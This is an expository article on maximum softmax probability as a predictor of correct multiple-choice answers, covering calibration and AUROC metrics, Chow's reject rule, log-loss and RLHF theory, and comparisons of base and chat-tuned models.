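# Maximum softmax probability as a predictor of correct answers in base and chat-tuned language models

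## What the top answer probability is and how its value is judged

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability in a language model's output distribution at the token where the model gives its answer. On a multiple-choice question that token is usually a letter, so the MSP is the probability of the letter the model picked. Researchers use it as a confidence score to predict whether the answer is right. It requires no extra training and no second query.

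A user who can see these probabilities mostly wants to know which answers to trust and which to check. The wording of an answer helps little, because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two similar examples from other uses of neural networks. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and a diagnosis system should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both systems need a score that drops when the network is likely to be wrong.

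The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can be judged on calibration or on correctness prediction. It is well calibrated if it matches the chance that the answer is right. It predicts correctness well if right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones, whatever the values are. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) found that chat models' top probabilities were mostly too high but still tended to separate right answers from wrong ones.

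### From logits to one answer probability

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Write $L(y;x)$ for the logit of token $y$ after the text $x$, and $V$ for the vocabulary. Then

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp L(y;x)}{\sum_{z\in V}\exp L(z;x)}$$

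The MSP is $\max_{y} P(y\mid x)$. The Max Logit, an alternative confidence score, is $\max_{y} L(y;x)$. The same token has the highest probability and the highest logit, since exponentiation preserves order, but the two scores can rank questions differently. Adding 5 to every logit raises the Max Logit by 5 and leaves every probability unchanged, so the Max Logit reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Calibration does not apply to the Max Logit because it is not a probability.

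The exponential also pushes the top token's probability quickly towards 1 as its lead in the logits grows. With two candidate tokens, a lead of 1 gives the top token 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95% and a lead of 5 gives over 99%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this fast growth as a reason why neural networks often make mistakes with high confidence.

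A language model produces a new probability distribution at every token, so a paragraph of free text has dozens of top probabilities, none of which is the probability that the paragraph is correct. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem. In one prompt, Plaut and colleagues asked how nitrogen can return directly from the atmosphere to the lithosphere, listed lightning, cellular respiration, air pollution and condensation as options A to D, and told the model to reply with only the letter and a period. If the model replies "A.", the token "A" gives the answer, and its probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Plaut and colleagues always took the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), so the letter in the reply is also the letter with the top probability. If a reply opens with other words, researchers need a rule for finding the letter.

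Multiple-choice questions also have the advantage that only one option is right. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) explains that if the training data contain several correct answers to a question, those answers have to share a total probability of at most 1, so each may get a low probability. A model asked to name a primary colour could put about a third on each of three correct answers. Its MSP would then be near 0.33 with no risk of error. When only one option is right, a low MSP cannot come from splitting probability among correct answers, so the format is a clean test of whether low probability goes with error.

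One ambiguity remains, and it affects the numbers. As *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes, the vocabulary is far larger than the set of options, so the likeliest next token need not be an option at all. Some researchers take the probability over the whole vocabulary. Others look only at the letters, pick the highest, and ignore whatever the model would actually have written. They may then renormalise, dividing by the total that the letters hold:

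$$\tilde P(k\mid x)=\frac{P(k\mid x)}{\sum_{j\in\{A,B,C,D\}}P(j\mid x)}$$

Suppose A has probability 0.40, B 0.05, C 0.03 and D 0.02, and the remaining 0.50 is spread in small amounts over words that might open a sentence. The MSP is 0.40 over the whole vocabulary and 0.80 after renormalising over the four letters. On a second question, A has 0.60 and the other letters have 0.35 between them, so the MSP is 0.60 over the whole vocabulary and 0.63 after renormalising. The second question scores higher than the first over the whole vocabulary but lower after renormalising, so the choice of convention can change the ranking of answers as well as their scores. The choice makes almost no difference when the letters have nearly all the probability, but *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that the four letters together often had extremely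 low probability in the open models it tested, and calls it concerning to force a choice in such cases. A renormalised MSP of 0.9 may then represent only a small part of the total probability.

These methods require access to a model's probabilities or logits. When Plaut and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's API returned probabilities but no logits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and neither for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini.

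### Base models and chat models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Post-training turns it into a chat model, which answers users and follows instructions. Many papers call chat models "instruction-tuned" or "aligned". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an influential post-training method. Its InstructGPT models have the same architecture as the base model GPT-3 and differ from it only through fine-tuning on human data. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

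Chat tuning starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as in pre-training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next and has a different target, a reward that represents how much people would like a response. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the procedure. Developers remove the SFT model's final output layer and train the model to map a prompt and a response to a single number, the reward. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the chat model so that its responses earn more reward. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new output distribution and that of the SFT model keeps the chat model from drifting too far, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

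Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), the loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that someone prefers one item to another depends on the difference between their scores.

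SFT still trains the model to predict the next token, whereas RLHF and DPO train it on preferences between whole answers. The base and chat versions of a model can therefore assign quite different probabilities to the same answer letter.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Write $a(p)$ for the chance that an answer is right when its MSP is $p$. By the standard that Guo and colleagues set out, a model is perfectly calibrated if the two numbers agree at every level of confidence:

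$$a(p)=p\quad\text{whenever } 0\le p\le 1$$

If a model is well calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers with an MSP of 0.8 should be right. The model is overconfident at that level if only sixty are right and underconfident if ninety-five are.

Nobody can verify this condition exactly from a finite test, because the MSP varies continuously and hardly any two answers share a value. The usual way round is to sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare, within each bin $B_m$, the share of right answers $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ with the average confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to a single number, the average gap weighted by how many of the $n$ answers each bin holds:

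$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. Accuracy and ECE can vary independently. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, with a 110-layer network. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

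The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A score of 0.25 is what one gets by putting 0.5 on everything.

Researchers compute both measures in different ways. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Plaut and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, which keeps detail where many answers cluster near 1. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use ten bins of equal width but score the probabilities of all four options, so each question supplies four probability–outcome pairs instead of one. Scoring all four can change the result considerably. If a model always puts 0.7 on its chosen letter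 and 0.1 on each of the others, and is right 70% of the time, its Brier score is 0.21 for the chosen letter alone and 0.12 across all four. Raw values from different papers are therefore often not comparable, though values within one paper are.

### Correctness prediction and AUROC

To use the MSP as a filter, one picks a threshold, trusts the answers above it and checks the rest. A low threshold lets more errors through and a high one flags more good answers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve traces this trade-off over every threshold, plotting the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass. The area under it, the AUROC, has a simple reading: it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_R$ right answers scoring $s_i$ and $n_W$ wrong answers scoring $e_j$,

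$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i=1}^{n_R}\sum_{j=1}^{n_W}\left(\mathbf 1[s_i>e_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=e_j]\right)$$

where ties count half. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%.

Suppose a model answers six questions. Its three right answers have MSPs of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, and its three wrong ones have 0.96, 0.90 and 0.80. The right answer has the higher MSP in eight of the nine possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (all except 0.95 against 0.96), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. The MSP is therefore a good filter here, but it greatly overstates the chance of being right, since the mean MSP is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.50. With ten bins of equal width, the ECE is 0.43.

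Halving all six numbers keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 8/9, but the mean falls to 0.46 and the ECE drops to 0.17. Any transformation that preserves order leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make calibration better or worse. A miscalibrated score may therefore still separate correct answers from wrong ones well, though it needs to be converted before it can be read as a probability of being correct.

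A model can be well calibrated even if its MSP doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model whose MSP is always 0.7 and which is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP is the same for right and wrong answers. Plaut and colleagues give the opposite case, a model whose MSP is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. This MSP separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but is miscalibrated. The table gives this model the same 70% accuracy so that the two cases can be compared.

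| Case | Accuracy | Mean MSP | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six answers above | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 89% |
| MSP always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 50% |
| MSP 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 100% |

The Brier scores in the last two rows are almost equal, though one model's MSP is useless for filtering out wrong answers and the other's is flawless. The Brier score mixes calibration and separation, so it does not show which of them a model lacks. The ECE in the last row is larger than the 0.17 difference between mean MSP and accuracy. An MSP of 0.9 is too low for answers that are always right, and 0.8 is much too high for answers that are always wrong. These two errors partly cancel in the overall mean but not in the ECE.

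A calibrated model must predict correctness better than chance, with an AUROC above 50%, unless it gives every answer the same probability, as the constant-0.7 model does. This follows from the definition of calibration, which requires answers with higher probabilities to be right more often. A model with a high AUROC can still be poorly calibrated.

### Where the idea comes from

Declining to answer when the top probability is low is older than modern neural networks. C. K. Chow, an IBM engineer who worked on character recognition, derived the rule in 1957 and analysed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine reading a smudged character can name it or reject it, and a rejected character goes to a rescan or a human. Chow's rule is to accept the likeliest class $k$ for a pattern $v$ only if

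$$\max_k P(k\mid v)\ \ge\ 1-t$$

and to reject otherwise. No other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. The threshold follows from the costs $W_e$ of an error, $W_r$ of a rejection and $W_c$ of a correct reading:

$$t=\frac{W_r-W_c}{W_e-W_c}$$

If a correct reading has no penalty and an error is penalized ten times as much as a rejection, then $t=0.1$ and the machine should answer only when the top probability is at least 0.9. The error rate among accepted patterns is also at most $t$, because each has at most a probability $t$ of being wrong. Later that year, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restated the rule with the threshold directly on the top probability, and its value again depended on the relative penalties for error and rejection.

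Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the distribution of top probabilities alone, without checking any answers. In the example of the six answers, this calculation would predict between five and six right answers, but only three were right. The rule's optimality, the cap and this calculation all assume that the probabilities are the true ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed using a separate threshold for each class. If the probabilities are calibrated, a user can calculate the threshold directly from the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. Without calibration, a threshold can still work, but someone has to find it by trying values on questions with known answers.

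Hendrycks and Gimpel made the MSP a standard baseline for neural networks by testing this weaker use. They trained classifiers on images, text and speech, and measured how well the MSP separated the test examples each classifier got right from those it got wrong. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and 82% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. But the mean MSP of the wrong answers was still 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, and a digit classifier given random noise had a mean MSP of 91%. They concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading in isolation but work well when compared with each other.

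Hendrycks and Gimpel also offered a rough grading of AUROC values, which they called debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80–90% good, 70–80% fair, 60–70% poor, and anything lower a failure. Even an excellent AUROC has to be judged alongside how common errors are. The digit classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of examples, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many flagged examples are real errors, was 48%. Random flagging would have scored 1.7%, so the signal was strong, but anyone using it to flag errors would still have seen many false alarms.

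*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat for general use. But its success with image and text classifiers does not show that it works for chat models. Those classifiers learned from labelled examples and have one output for each class, whereas a chat model spreads its probability over an entire vocabulary and is often trained last on which responses people prefer.

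## Why pre-training makes probabilities accurate and how post-training can change them

### Why log loss favours true probabilities

Pre-training minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy. At each token the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability near 0 costs a great deal. Suppose the training text contains many exam questions that the model cannot tell apart, and that option $k$ is the answer to a fraction $q_k$ of them. If the model gives option $k$ the probability $p_k$, its average loss on these questions is

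$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k = H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, the entropy of the true frequencies, does not depend on the model. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if $p=q$. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies.

Suppose a model chooses between two options and its top-ranked option is right 70% of the time. Its average loss (in natural logarithms, as throughout) is 0.61 if it gives that option a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.69 at 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99.

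A model can lower its log loss by better predicting which of its answers are correct, as well as by improving its calibration. Suppose it learns to split these questions into two halves, and its top answer is right 90% of the time in one half and 50% in the other. Its average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.51 if it gives its top answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 instead of 0.7 throughout. Calibration is perfect in both cases, but the AUROC rises from 50% to 74%. How much a model can improve in this way depends on what it can learn about the questions.

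### The local-optimality argument

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, so the calculation above does not show that real models are calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) assume only that training makes the easy improvements, a much weaker premise that they take from work by Błasiok and colleagues on classifiers. In their example, a model is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence on all these questions would reduce the loss without requiring new knowledge about any of them. If the adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it.

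For multiple-choice questions the argument takes only a few lines. Consider all the questions on which the MSP is $p$, and let $a(p)$ again be the share that the model gets right. Multiply the probability of the top option by a factor $s$, then renormalise so that the options sum to 1. The average loss changes by

$$\Delta(s)=\log(1-p+ps)-a(p)\log s,\qquad \Delta'(1)=p-a(p)$$

The slope of the loss at $s=1$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, is the confidence minus the accuracy. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a factor slightly below 1 lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, the slope is negative and a factor slightly above 1 lowers the loss. If the slope is zero, the model is calibrated at this level, and no factor lowers the loss because the loss is convex in $\log s$.

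In the example, a factor of 0.64 lowers the confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question. The reduction shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the accuracy were 68%, correcting the confidence would reduce the loss by only 0.0009. Because correcting small errors reduces the loss so little, the argument gives a reason to expect good calibration but not exact calibration.

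Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version in which the factor can be any function of the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss on them. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss by much.

### What the theory assumes and predicts

Nakkiran and colleagues mainly wanted to explain calibration on open questions. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" or "It's Paris", so they add up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning and take the largest total as the confidence. Adjusting this confidence is harder than adjusting the probability of one letter, because the model has to change its next-token probabilities from the first token onwards, which requires an estimate of which answer it will end up giving. A one-letter answer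 avoids this difficulty because the output distribution at that token already contains the MSP.

The equivalence between calibration and local optimality is a theorem, but the theory also assumes that pre-training finds every easily learned adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues have proved a weaker result related to this assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it has access to the model's running estimates of its own answer. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that it is easy to learn.

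The theory concerns the loss on new text, which may explain why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training as the held-out loss gets worse.

The theory also covers only the distribution on which the model trained, so the test questions have to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training data are broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on ordinary test sets too. They expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. An unusual prompt format could also make the test questions too different from the training text.

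Given these conditions, the theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but does not rule it out. It also predicts calibration problems when a model reasons step by step before answering, since the model usually cannot predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 replies and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.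 Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. On grade-school problems their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly. For five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. Both were poor for step-by-step answers and for the smallest model when it had to write full sentences. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, though it comes from one family of models on one dataset. None of these experiments used multiple-choice letters, and Nakkiran and colleagues regard multiple choice as a special case that earlier work had already studied well.

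The theory is less clear about supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT keeps the log loss, so under the theory an SFT model can stay calibrated. However, SFT minimises that loss on example replies to users, and a low loss there does not guarantee calibration on an exam. In the one model family where Nakkiran and colleagues compared SFT with DPO, the SFT model was better calibrated. They attributed the damage to calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in their 2025 abstract, and to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in the later conference abstract.

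### Calibrated models still make errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use almost the same calculation to explain why base models state falsehoods. They multiply by $s$ the probability of every text that the model considers likelier than a certain threshold. The size of the slope at $s=1$ is then

$$\delta=\bigl|\hat p(A)-p(A)\bigr|$$

where $A$ is the set of texts above the threshold, $\hat p(A)$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in it, and $p(A)$ is the share of the training text that does. If $\delta$ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so a well-trained base model should have a small $\delta$. This is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it involves a single threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would also have a $\delta$ of zero.

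Kalai and colleagues then show that a model with a small $\delta$ must make errors on facts that its training data do not settle. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors need not mislead someone who can see the probabilities. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would spread its probability over the whole year, giving an MSP near 1/365.

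Their bound for multiple-choice questions does not involve calibration at all. With $C$ options and one right answer,

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the chance that an answer sampled from the model is wrong. Kalai and colleagues also label each option as right or wrong by comparing its probability with a threshold, on a test set that is half right options and half random wrong ones. $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error rate in this labeling that any model of the same type can reach with any threshold. Blind guessing among four options meets the bound exactly, because its answers are wrong 75% of the time, its labels are wrong 50% of the time, and 1.5 × 50% is 75%. The bound relates accuracy to how well probabilities separate right options from wrong ones. It does not give an AUROC for the MSP, because that AUROC compares only the chosen answers.

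*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means a small $\delta$, so that the model's output matches its training text. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday no longer writes like its training text, so its $\delta$ is large. Its MSP could still match its accuracy whenever it has to pick an answer letter, so the remark does not imply that a good chat model must have a miscalibrated MSP.

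### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue in both papers that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the right answer, because a guess may earn the point and a wrong answer carries no penalty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in their 2025 paper, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

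"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses $c/(1-c)$ points, where $c$ is the confidence above which the model should answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the answer's chance of being right is above $c$, which is Chow's rejection rule written as an exam instruction. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

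The *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. When instructed to use thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models would have scored below zero under the respective error penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often for their accuracy. The test examined only the models' written responses, so it doesn't show whether their token probabilities were low on the questions they should have declined.

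Using grades as a training reward can change the MSP itself. Suppose a training algorithm samples an answer from the model and gives a reward of 1 if it is right. The expected reward is $\sum_k p_k q_k$, which is linear in the model's probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the likeliest option. In the earlier example, where the favourite is right 70% of the time, the expected reward is 0.58 if the model gives the favourite a probability of 0.7, 0.66 at 0.9 and 0.70 at 1. At a probability of 1, the expected log loss would be infinite, because the favourite is sometimes wrong.

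Choosing between finished models by benchmark accuracy has no such effect on the MSP, because under greedy decoding a correct answer scores the same at a probability of 0.40 as at 0.99. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), which reports no new experiments, claims that current training and evaluation reward confident guessing. That claim therefore applies to token probabilities mainly through the training reward. A summary of a talk by Vempala, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the stronger claim that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys calibration. The linear reward above has that effect even on questions where the model cannot abstain.

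### The optimum under a reward and a KL penalty

RLHF does not normally maximise reward alone, since the KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. The best compromise between the two has an exact formula. Write $p_0(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ in the SFT model, $r(y)$ for its reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. RLHF aims for the distribution $p$ that maximises

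$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

To find it, define a new distribution in which $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting into $J$ gives

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is zero only if $p=p^*$, so the new probability at the optimum is proportional to the old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the same formula, so in principle DPO has the same target.

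With two options, the formula adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the top answer. If $\Delta$ is the reward of the top answer minus the reward of the other,

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

If the top answer has an advantage of $2\beta$ on every question, its odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. An MSP of 0.60 means odds of 1.5, which become 11.1, so the MSP rises to 0.917. An MSP of 0.90 rises to 0.985.

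The two questions keep their order, as does every other pair, so the AUROC does not change. If the old values were calibrated, the new ones are not, because the top answers are the same and the model is still right on 60% and 90% of such questions. With equal numbers of both kinds, the ECE rises from zero to 0.20. This change is the adjustment from the local-optimality argument with $s=7.4$. It raises the log loss of a calibrated model, and nothing in the reward objective corrects it.

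With more than two options, questions still keep the same order by MSP if post-training raises the ratio of the top answer's probability to each other option's by the same factor $s$ on every question. If the original MSP is $p$, the new MSP is $ps/(1-p+ps)$, which rises with $p$ however the remaining probability is spread.

A reward model, however, may give the top answer a large advantage on one question and a small one on another. The log-odds of 0.60 and 0.90 differ by $\log 6$, or 1.79. If the advantage on the question at 0.60 exceeds the advantage on the question at 0.90 by more than $1.79\beta$, the question that started at 0.60 ends up with the higher top-answer probability.

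| Reward advantage of the top answer | MSP that was 0.60 | MSP that was 0.90 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\beta$ on both questions | 0.917 | 0.985 | Kept |
| $4\beta$ on the first, $\beta$ on the second | 0.988 | 0.961 | Reversed |
| $10\beta$ on both questions | 0.99997 | 0.999995 | Kept, but hardly visible |

Differences in reward advantage between questions can also improve the ranking. For example, a model may have an MSP of 0.70 on two questions but answer only one correctly. If the reward model gives the right answer an advantage of $2\beta$ and gives no advantage to either answer on the other question, the MSP rises to 0.945 for the right answer and stays at 0.70 for the wrong one, so the right answer now ranks higher. Whether post-training raises or lowers the AUROC therefore depends on whether the reward advantages are larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Reward model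 biases unrelated to correctness only add noise to the ranking.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a weaker penalty. As $\beta$ shrinks, a fixed reward advantage becomes a larger multiple of $\beta$, so every MSP approaches 1. In exact arithmetic, the order survives for any positive $\beta$, and the AUROC falls to 50% only in the limit, where all questions tie. Standard 32-bit arithmetic produces ties before that limit, because it rounds both probabilities to exactly 1 at an advantage of $20\beta$. The difference remains in the logits, which give log-odds of 20.4 and 22.2, but the MSP no longer indicates which answer is more likely to be right.

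### Uniform sharpening can also change the order

Post-training might instead sharpen the whole distribution, as a temperature below 1 does. The KL formula gives this result if the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of the old probability. With $r(y)=b\log p_0(y)$, where $b$ is a positive constant, the optimum is

$$p^*(y)\ \propto\ p_0(y)^{1/T},\qquad T=\frac{\beta}{\beta+b}$$

Setting $b=\beta$ gives a temperature of 0.5, which squares every probability and renormalises.

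With two options, this sharpening keeps all questions in the same order by MSP, because it multiplies every log-odds by the same number. With more options, the order can change, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. A question with probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) keeps an MSP of 0.50, since the two leading options stay tied at any temperature. In a question with (0.45, 0.19, 0.18, 0.18), no other option is close to the top one, and the same sharpening raises the MSP from 0.45 to 0.67, well above that of the first question.

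Moderate sharpening swaps the order of two high-confidence questions only if their MSPs were already fairly close. For example, with four options and a temperature of 0.5, an MSP of 0.80 rises to 0.98 if the other three options share the remaining probability equally. It overtakes an MSP of 0.85 that has all the remaining probability on one other option, which rises to 0.97. An MSP of 0.90 with the remainder on one option rises to 0.99 and stays ahead. Applying a temperature of 2 afterwards reverses the swaps, because it restores the original probabilities and therefore their order and calibration.

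To find out how closely real post-training resembles uniform sharpening, researchers have to measure the same model before and after it. The formula gives the new probabilities only once the rewards are known, and a real training run may stop well short of the optimum. If the change is nearly uniform, most of the ranking stays the same and a single fitted temperature can correct much of the miscalibration. If the change varies widely from question to question, one temperature cannot undo it and the AUROC may move in either direction. Developers now publish little data that would help answer this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

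## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

### The first comparisons

The most direct way to measure the effect of post-training is to give the same questions to a base model and the chat model made from it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), as a quick addition to a much longer study of base models. They tested four of the company's base models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same training setup, so they differ mainly in size.

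Each prompt stated a question, listed the options with letters in brackets and ended with the word "Answer:". The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests for language models, and from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Three other sets covered logic puzzles, reading comprehension and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

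The largest model was well calibrated on all of these. Calibration improved with size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. Accuracy also rose with size, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG Bench tasks. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, which Nakkiran and colleagues later named as a likely exception to their theory.

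Calibration depended a good deal on the format and was worse in BIG Bench's default, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect good calibration if the model could not see the options, because the probability of a single answer would then be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

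They also replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and adding twenty solved examples to the prompt did not fix this. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare a few concrete answers, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of the others is right. A base model's MSP of 0.9 is therefore good evidence that one option beats the rest, but weaker evidence that the option is true when the list may not contain the right answer. The models did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. The largest was well calibrated there except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

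Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained with RLHF, from the same base models, to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected them on three separate test sets.

This is roughly what uniform sharpening would produce. A temperature of 2.5 exactly undoes sharpening at a temperature of 0.4, which corresponds to $b=1.5\beta$ in the KL formula. On a question with two options, that sharpening raises an MSP of 0.70 to 0.89. Kadavath and colleagues point to a similar result from earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a plain language model run at a lower temperature.

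A calibrated MSP that varies between questions must have an AUROC above 50%. Since changing the temperature repaired the RLHF model's calibration, its probabilities still contained information about which answers were right. Kadavath and colleagues plotted only calibration curves for this model, so its probabilities may have contained less of this information than the base model's. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

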